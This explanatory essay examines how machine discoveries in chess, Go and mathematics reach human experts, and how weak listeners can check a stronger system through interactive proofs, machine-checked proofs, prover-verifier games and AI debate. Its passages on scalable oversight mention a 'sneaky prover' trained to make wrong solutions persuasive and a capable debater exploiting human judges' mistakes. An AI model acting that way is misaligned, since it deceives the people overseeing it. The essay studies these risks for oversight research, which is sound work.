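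That advantage would probably matter less to the treasurer, because the populariser can talk to her. At the pace of a recorded lesson, he would speak more than 2,200 words in 14 minutes, more than the AI wrote. Human persuaders in the experiments also couldn't paste in prepared text. A populariser with a good script could deliver as much as the AI, unless the listener asked for facts he didn't have ready.

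The AI also has limited room to gain by writing more. If listeners read without a pause for all 14 minutes, they could take in about 3,300 words, less than twice what the AI wrote. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the word count and the logarithmic pattern continued, the extra words would add only about two more points. In practice they might add less, because listeners also need time to think and reply.

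A far more capable system would therefore have to persuade people more with each word, and the tie is only weak evidence that it couldn't. The models were commercial systems trained for general use, and the researchers controlled the length of their messages mainly by asking for shorter ones. A model that is good at choosing facts for a long reply may not be good at choosing the best 50 words. We would expect a tie with human experts if both had reached a ceiling, but also if AI had just reached the human level and was still improving, as chess programs once did.

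We learn even less from the experiments about how well such a system could explain its ideas. Listeners had already heard of most of the issues, such as immigration or taxes, and could follow a new claim without first learning several others. Explaining the glacier is different, because the treasurer can't use what she hears about drainage until she understands pressure. Thirty-seven separate facts might be enough to win her vote even if she still couldn't say why the ice moves.

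## Passing machine discoveries on to human experts

The policy arguments and exam lessons in these experiments used familiar material, unlike the system's new account of the glacier. The closest real cases to such an account come from chess, Go and mathematics, where machines have found things the best humans had missed. The listeners in those cases were professionals, who already had most of the concepts they needed.

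### The human window

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the computer scientist Kenneth Thompson presented a program that perfectly played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The AI researcher Donald Michie describes in *Human Window on the World* (1985) how the machine worked backwards to find the best move in each of about four million positions, then stored the moves in a table. To play, it only had to look up the position on the board.

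The side with the queen can force a win from almost every position, and chess masters can normally do so against any human. But in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's account of two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, who tried many times to beat the table's perfect defence and failed. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but could not learn them from the program or from Thompson, because the table held only positions and moves.

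In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Michie discussed the "human window", his term for knowledge that people can both understand and carry out themselves. Anyone could follow Thompson's table if he printed it like a telephone directory, but no entry shows why its move is good, and some of the moves look wrong even to masters. The table is also too long to memorise, since learning it at one entry a minute would take 33 years of full-time work.

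The other extreme is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end of the game. A person can easily understand how it works but can't carry out the search. To use rough, invented figures, suppose the side with the queen has 20 possible moves at each turn and the other side has 10. Looking five moves ahead for each side would mean following 200⁵, or 320 billion, lines of play.

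Van Emden and Vellino describe programs between these extremes, which need much less memory than the table and much less calculation than the full search. One kind has rules that match types of position with moves. Another divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searches only as far as the next goal. A person could learn to play this way and give a reason for each move.

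Van Emden and Vellino argue that these middle versions would also use the fewest resources on a suitable computer, since each extreme needs an enormous amount of either memory or processing. Concepts like "drive the king to the edge" are therefore useful to any mind with limited resources. But a machine with vastly more memory and speed than a person would probably balance memory and processing differently. The most efficient version for that machine could then fall outside the human window, and it would have to do extra work to find one that people could use. Michie thought researchers should find out, task by task, whether such a version exists.

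In the 1970s, the steel company Hoogovens had a computer control a rolling mill and kept human operators to override the computer if something was about to go wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing, so at first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working better than they could. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

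### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is much harder to get at than knowledge stored in a table, because it is spread across the weights of a neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

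Their method starts from AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, and the researchers compared the line it judged best with lines it had judged clearly worse. At each position in a line, they recorded the activity of the neurons in one layer of the network as a list of numbers, *z*. They then searched for a list of weights, *v*, one for each neuron, such that

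*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻,

where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each neuron's activity by its weight and adding up the results. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with activity (2, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) in the rejected one. With all the weight on the third neuron, the preferred line scores 5 and the rejected one scores 1, so whatever that neuron responds to may be part of the reason for the plan. The real search used many such comparisons at once and favoured solutions with few neurons, because Schut and colleagues wanted to keep anything irrelevant out of each concept.

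They then kept only concepts that passed two tests:

- For novelty, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, AlphaZero's games produced more independent patterns of activity, although the positions themselves were no more varied. A concept passed if it contained information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones.
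- For teachability, they showed examples of the concept to another AI program that didn't know it. The concept passed if the program then improved faster at playing similar positions. Examples of a random *v* produced no such improvement.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White is attacking Black's king. Most players would bring a rook into the attack by capturing on the square h5. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

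They therefore taught with positions instead of sentences. Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. The scores show how often the grandmaster found AlphaZero's solution:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
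| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 46%. Because new puzzles test near transfer, this is much better evidence of learning than their own comments, which suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But the samples are very small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the other, whose improvement would then be one extra puzzle.

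The final puzzles might also have been a little easier than the first ones. A grandmaster who noticed that the solutions tended to be slow and odd-looking could have done better simply by distrusting the first natural move, which is a useful lesson but much vaguer than the concepts Schut and colleagues meant to teach. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

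The result modestly supports the view that people can learn concepts that only a machine had. It provides little evidence about the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, because the teachability test would probably have removed any idea that was very hard to learn from examples. The concepts that passed often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans develop fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, habits that AlphaZero never acquired. If they are right, the grandmasters had to set aside these habits more than they had to learn unfamiliar ideas.

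People designed the search for concepts, the filters and the lessons, while AlphaZero supplied the moves. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the moves had in common, so AlphaZero was not their teacher in any ordinary sense.

### What Go players learned from their programs

The improvement of professional Go players offers evidence from far more people. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

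*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises Choi and colleagues' finding that the quality of players' moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program of the same kind came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of two percentage points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

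The programs themselves probably caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use such a program, with players who could. Only those with access improved significantly. Military service determined who went without, rather than ambition or talent, so this comparison is more convincing than one between players who chose to use the program and players who didn't.

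It is less clear whether the players learned the reasons behind the moves or only the moves themselves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that checked how often a program like AlphaGo Zero would have made the same moves as human players in games from the last 300 years. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, which could mean that players were copying programs. Shin and colleagues also found that human play became more inventive, and that more novel play was associated with better decisions. But even a move that no human had played before may be one that the player saw a program make.

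Copying works best in the opening, where the same positions recur. Later in the game almost every position is new, so players can't rely on memorised answers. If later moves also improved, players must have learned something more general, though it might be a better feel for good positions rather than reasons they could state. The overall gain of two percentage points doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

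Go players saw AlphaGo win in 2016, but average play didn't improve until they could use a program of their own, which suggests that seeing a superhuman player's moves was not enough. With such a program, a player can try a different move and immediately see how the program responds and whether its estimate of his chances has fallen. He can repeat this until he has a theory of why the move was bad. This is more like experimenting with a simulated glacier than hearing one explained, because the player has to come up with the theory himself.

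Chess players gained less from the same technology. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves by elite players from 1985 to 2021 and found that neural-network engines had so far not significantly improved the best players' play. The world's leading player, Magnus Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style. A change of style doesn't necessarily make a player stronger, though. Chess players had been training with engines stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, so they may already have learned most of what they could from a machine that shows moves without reasons.

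### A proof that experts struggle to read

Mathematicians expect more than a correct answer from a proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. The question is whether a smooth flow can ever break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. The system produced a proof that it can, for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

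According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper. OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check line by line, and few mathematicians doubt the result. But two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that as it stood the paper "doesn't teach us much". In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that any human had completely verified the proof.

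Mathematicians had spent weeks on the 166-page paper, and its length doesn't explain the trouble they had. At 400 words a page, it comes to about 66,000 words, and an adult could read that much ordinary non-fiction in under five hours.

There is also little sign that the ideas are too strange for people. Specialists were already close to a solution, and Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI in August to prove a similar breakdown for the simpler equations of a frictionless fluid. Readers with this background would have found little that was conceptually new.

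Their complaints are mostly about the writing. Gómez-Serrano said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas build on each other. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called it terribly written. He is not a neutral judge, because he is in a dispute with OpenAI over how it came to work on the problem. But he also criticized his own preliminary paper, which relied heavily on AI and which he said he had rushed out in response. He said that his paper's introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

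A reader who doesn't know which 10 pages matter has to study all 166 with equal care. If each routine page takes an hour to work through and each important one a day, an introduction that tells her which is which could save her weeks. A good explainer selects and orders material in this way. The system that found the proof either couldn't do this well or had not been made to. A computer can check an unreadable proof as easily as a clear one, so if the system learned mainly by passing such checks, its training would have done little to improve its writing.

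The episode therefore shows that a machine can be far better than people at finding a proof but worse than an ordinary mathematician at presenting it. It doesn't show how well the system could explain the proof if its developers worked on that.

People did more of the work in another case from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and produced a 125-page record of its reasoning. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, verified the proof and published a companion paper. Readers who wanted to understand the result could then start with that paper.

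Such help is hard to provide for hundreds of results at once. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 14 years to digest them all. Specialists in different fields can share the work, but they also have their own research to do.

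OpenAI published 10 summaries of how its unreleased model had approached selected math problems. It also plans to improve the exposition in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that mathematicians still had to assess the manuscripts when they came out, so it is too early to know how readable they are. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. If a machine can produce results in hours that take people weeks to absorb, the backlog will keep growing unless explanations improve or people decide that most results aren't worth understanding.

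### When mathematicians could not explain a proof to one another

Explanation can also fail when no machine is involved. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers *a* and *b* that have no common factor, and their sum *c*. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of all the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *r* is larger. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *r* is 330. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is only 30. The conjecture is that for any power *p* greater than 1, however close to 1, *c* exceeds *r*ᵖ in only finitely many cases.

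In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They depended on a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own extensive vocabulary, and other number theorists struggled for years to follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German mathematicians, spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and came away convinced that one crucial step didn't work. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications had removed essential distinctions from his theory. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021, but most specialists elsewhere remained unconvinced.

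Mochizuki's listeners were among the most capable in the world, wanted to understand, and could question him in person. If he is right, he still failed to get the idea across to them. If Scholze and Stix are right, they understood the argument well enough to find the mistake, and there was no valid proof to explain. So the case alone can't show that some ideas are too hard to explain. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the computer check has largely removed this ambiguity, so readers who are stuck can be fairly sure that there is a valid proof to understand.

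Mochizuki's complaint also points to a risk in any simplified explanation. Listeners tend to translate a new idea into terms they already know, and may lose the part that was new. A label like "manoeuvring across the whole board" could mislead a chess player in the same way. Scholze and Stix could at least set out their simplified version and argue about whether it left out anything essential, but someone outside the field would not know what to look for.

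### The same discoveries for lay listeners

The treasurer could learn very little from the lessons that helped the grandmasters. A grandmaster is surprised when AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 because he can see the attack it has given up, but a beginner has no reason to find the move stranger than any other. The equivalent lesson about the glacier would be a set of measurements from 20 glaciers, some of which had surged. A glaciologist might notice that the water pressure under the ice rose before each surge, while the treasurer wouldn't know which columns to look at.

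Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly for this reason. They cited the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best in the range between what they can do alone and what they can do with help, and hoped AlphaZero's concepts would be in that range for the world's best players. The treasurer's conceptual gap is much wider, and none of these cases tested how well a machine could close a gap like hers.

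Laypeople did learn what the Navier–Stokes result was. Smithsonian Magazine described a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and Science News described one that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. Readers can remember that picture, but they can't learn from it why friction within the fluid fails to slow the vortex, so they couldn't work out whether a thicker fluid would behave differently. Journalists can describe a result before anyone has explained the proof well, but they need a good explanation before they can simplify one for laypeople.

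A lay listener is easier to satisfy than an expert in one respect. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's exact plan, and mathematicians want to reuse a proof's methods, but the treasurer needs to know only enough to judge the danger to a road. A beginner can see why it helps to drive an enemy king to the edge of the board, where it has fewer escape squares, long before he can win the ending against a perfect defence.

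## Convincing a listener who cannot follow the reasoning

The treasurer may never understand why the glacier surges, because an hour is too short or the idea is beyond her, but she will still have to vote on the road. To vote sensibly, she only needs to know whether the system's forecast is right. She can't just take its word, since a persuasive speaker could also convince her of a false forecast. Computer scientists have found ways for someone with little time to test the claims of a far more capable speaker whom she doesn't trust, and for some kinds of claim these tests are extremely reliable.

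### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the balls differ in colour, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If he gets all 20 right, she can be confident that the colours differ, though she still has no idea what red looks like.

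This is a simple interactive proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a statement is true. The checker has limited time and asks questions that depend on random choices. The method has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the checker.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince her, however clever it is, except with a small probability. She can make that probability as small as she likes by repeating the test.

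For several years after computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in 1985, nobody knew whether questioning a prover could establish much more than reading a written proof. That changed in December 1989 with a method that Lund, Fortnow and colleagues describe in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. Within two weeks, Adi Shamir had used it to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same, a result he published in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). IP contains the problems that a checker can settle in a reasonable time by questioning a prover, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

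This is surprising because a computer with modest memory might need longer than the age of the universe to solve some of these problems. For example, the full tree of moves behind the queen sacrifice that Barak and Edelman describe may be enormous, but a computer can search it one line at a time without using much memory. The theorem therefore applies to games like chess, played on boards of any size with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. A powerful enough prover could convince a checker that the sacrifice wins, even if no explanation was short enough for her to follow.

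So a more capable speaker can help a weak listener establish far more than she could alone. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem she couldn't solve quickly by herself, but nearly all computer scientists believe it does. The theorem also implies that even a prover of unlimited power can't convince her of answers to problems outside PSPACE in this way. She can go further if she questions two provers who can't communicate with each other and compares their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. The method of Lund and colleagues also helped to prove that result.

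### How the sum-check protocol works

Their method is now known as the sum-check protocol, and a small example shows why it is so hard to cheat. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so that 100 counts as 3. Let

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *xy* + 2*y*.

The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 7 when *x* and *y* each take the values 0 and 1. The checker tests this without adding up the four values:

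1. The prover sends the expression 3*x* + 2, which it says is *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1). The checker works out its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 5, and confirms that they sum to 7.
2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The expression gives 32, so the prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) is 32.
3. The prover sends 10 + 12*y*, which it says is *g*(10, *y*). Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 22, which sum to 32.
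4. She picks a random number for *y*, say 5, and the expression gives 70. She then works out *g*(10, 5) herself. It is 10 + 50 + 10 = 70, so she accepts the claim.

As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out, the last step is the only time the checker has to evaluate *g* herself.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 8. It would have had to send an expression whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 8, such as 4*x* + 2. The true expression is 3*x* + 2, and two different straight lines meet at no more than one point (here, *x* = 0). Unless the checker happened to pick 0, the prover would have to defend another false sum. When she picked 10, for example, it would have to claim 42 instead of 32 and send another false line, which could match the true one for at most one of the 97 possible values of *y*. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 97 chance of going undetected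 in each round, and at most a 2 in 97 chance, or about 2%, over both. Three independent runs would reduce this to less than 1 in 100,000.

The checker saves little work here, because adding up four values is easy. But with 60 variables there would be 2⁶⁰ values, and a computer adding a billion per second would need more than 36 years. The checker would need only 60 rounds and one evaluation of *g*. If no variable were raised to a power above one, and the arithmetic used a prime near a billion instead of 97, the checker would accept a false claim with a probability of at most about 60 in a billion.

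### What the theorem assumes and laypeople lack

The treasurer can't question the system about the glacier in this way, because "the glacier will probably surge within ten years" is not a statement about sums. Someone would first have to turn it into one by choosing equations for the ice and the water beneath it. The system could then prove to her that the equations predict a surge, but not that the real glacier obeys them, because that depends on measurements.

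Ordinary arguments also don't spread an error around as the sum-check protocol does. In that protocol, a prover who lies about one number has to send a line that is wrong almost everywhere, so almost any question exposes the lie. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the contrasting example of someone checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, she has to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. By the PCP theorem, every formal proof has a longer version that does spread errors around in a similar way. A computer can judge with 99% accuracy whether the proof is valid by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen letters of that version, however long it is. But nobody knows how to rewrite an informal explanation of a glacier in this way.

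The theorem also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake, but even a careful person is likely to make one in a long series of calculations. Zhang and colleagues work out what can still be guaranteed when a human checker makes mistakes. In their protocol, the checker rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check, so adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time and wrongly rejects a true one 2% of the time. After five checks, she would accept about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. After 20 checks, she would accept almost no false claims, but she would also reject a third of true ones.

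They also prove that a person can do better with many small checks than with one large check requiring the same total effort, provided the small ones are sufficiently easier. They didn't test this theoretical result on people. They cite 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

The treasurer would also need a reason to trust the protocol itself. Somebody would have to explain why two different lines meet only once and why that makes lying risky. But the same explanation works for every claim, so she would have to learn it only once, and human teachers can already give it.

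### Letting a computer check the proof

The listener could avoid arithmetic mistakes by having a computer do the checking. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians already rely on this kind of check for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

People can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but they have to trust the checking program and the statement it checked. The program is usually safer to trust than the statement. Designers try to keep the part that judges each step small enough for others to inspect, and mathematicians use the same program for many proofs, so a serious fault has a good chance of being found.

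The statement needs more care because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim. A careless author might assume that the whole bed of the glacier is frozen and, elsewhere in the definitions, that water flows along it. Because contradictory assumptions imply everything, the computer would accept any conclusion about such a glacier, including that it will surge tomorrow. The proof would be valid, but the treasurer would learn nothing from it about any real glacier.

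Differences between statements can also be subtle, and a reader who misses one could easily be wrong about what the computer checked. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) includes a theorem that limits how often a false claim survives, based on the polynomial's total degree. For *g* this is 2, because the term *xy* multiplies two variables together, so the theorem guarantees only that a false claim survives with probability at most 4/97. The limit of 2/97 comes from a separate, tighter theorem that uses the highest power of any single variable, which is 1. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), which covers a larger protocol that relies on sum-check, imports the machine-checked sum-check theorem instead of proving it again, and also uses the textbook version with separate degrees.

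With a machine-checked proof, the system would have much less to explain to the treasurer. It could skip the reasoning, which might be hundreds of pages long, and spend the hour on the theorem's assumptions, terms and conclusion. Skill at explaining would still matter, because she could misunderstand the theorem. She would also need separate evidence that the equations fit her glacier, such as a record of correct forecasts for other glaciers.

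### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Most useful claims don't have a formal proof, so researchers have also tried to train models to write ordinary solutions that weaker readers can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes early experiments at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. Training a model only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems made it much more accurate but made its solutions harder to follow. It began to solve each problem in several different ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on.

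Kirchner and colleagues then trained models by having them play a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played the "sneaky" prover. The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds, and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

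By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model did. But it still solved fewer than a model trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%.

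Kim and Lee suggest that making solutions easier to check lowers accuracy partly because one model has to find the answer and present it clearly in the same text. They trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model could check. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method. This fits the idea that the best way to explain a discovery often differs from the way someone found it. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the older method may have done badly because it gave the model no chance to reason before it wrote its solution.

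The 2024 result is relevant to whether a system could learn to explain by practising on AI listeners, because training the model against a small verifier also made its solutions easier for people to judge. But the contractors only had to tell right solutions from wrong ones, for problems most adults could solve themselves. Nobody tested whether they could apply what they read to a new problem.

The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues say they may have chosen poor settings for the smallest verifiers, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions at all. If so, there may be a similar limit for people facing a much more capable mind, though we can't infer where it would be from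 a ratio of computing power between two language models.

### Hearing two AI systems argue

A listener may also judge better if two capable speakers argue in front of her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Suppose one system tells the treasurer that the glacier won't surge, and the other replies that this forecast ignores the water pressure in one borehole. She can look up the reading herself, even though she would never have thought to check it.

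Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser who argues for a randomly chosen answer, and so is wrong about half the time. Two recent experiments measured how often people chose the right answer before and after hearing the AI:

| Experiment | What people heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
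| Science and technology (2026) | Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology (2026) | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants could question the AI over three rounds, and the debaters and advisers could cite reference sources. When a single adviser argued against a participant's correct answer, the participant gave it up about half the time. When the adviser was right and the participant wrong, the participant changed sides 75% of the time. Among people with mainstream views, debate protected correct beliefs much better than a single adviser did. Among sceptics, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

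*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered topics that few laypeople know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each participant in the debate group read one short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement is statistically reliable (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which would put the margin of error at about 10 points, so the final accuracy may not have been better than chance. The group also started about 10 points below the people with a single adviser, which gave it more room to improve.

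In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about a different claim on the same topic as the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic airliners might be asked about an accident in 2000. This is closer to a test of understanding, since the debate hadn't covered the answer. People were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

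Combining several people's answers helped more. When confident people's votes carried more weight, groups chose the right answer 65% of the time after debate, up from 46% before. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. A town council might therefore do better if its members heard both sides and voted separately than if it relied on the treasurer alone.

These results fit Palod and colleagues' finding that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw arguments on both sides. But neither debate experiment included a group that just read reliable sources, so the results don't show that debate works better than an hour of ordinary research. Carro and colleagues also report that in earlier studies, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but did not consistently help otherwise.

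Debate is also far less reliable than an interactive proof. People chose wrongly after 30% of the debates in one experiment and 42% in the other, while a liar gets past the small sum-check example about 2% of the time. Debate with human judges also has no guarantee like the sum-check limit, which holds however capable the prover is. The debaters in both experiments were told to argue their side but were not specially trained to persuade human judges. A much more capable debater might learn which mistakes people make most often and exploit them, whichever side it was on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods to supervise more capable systems in its products.
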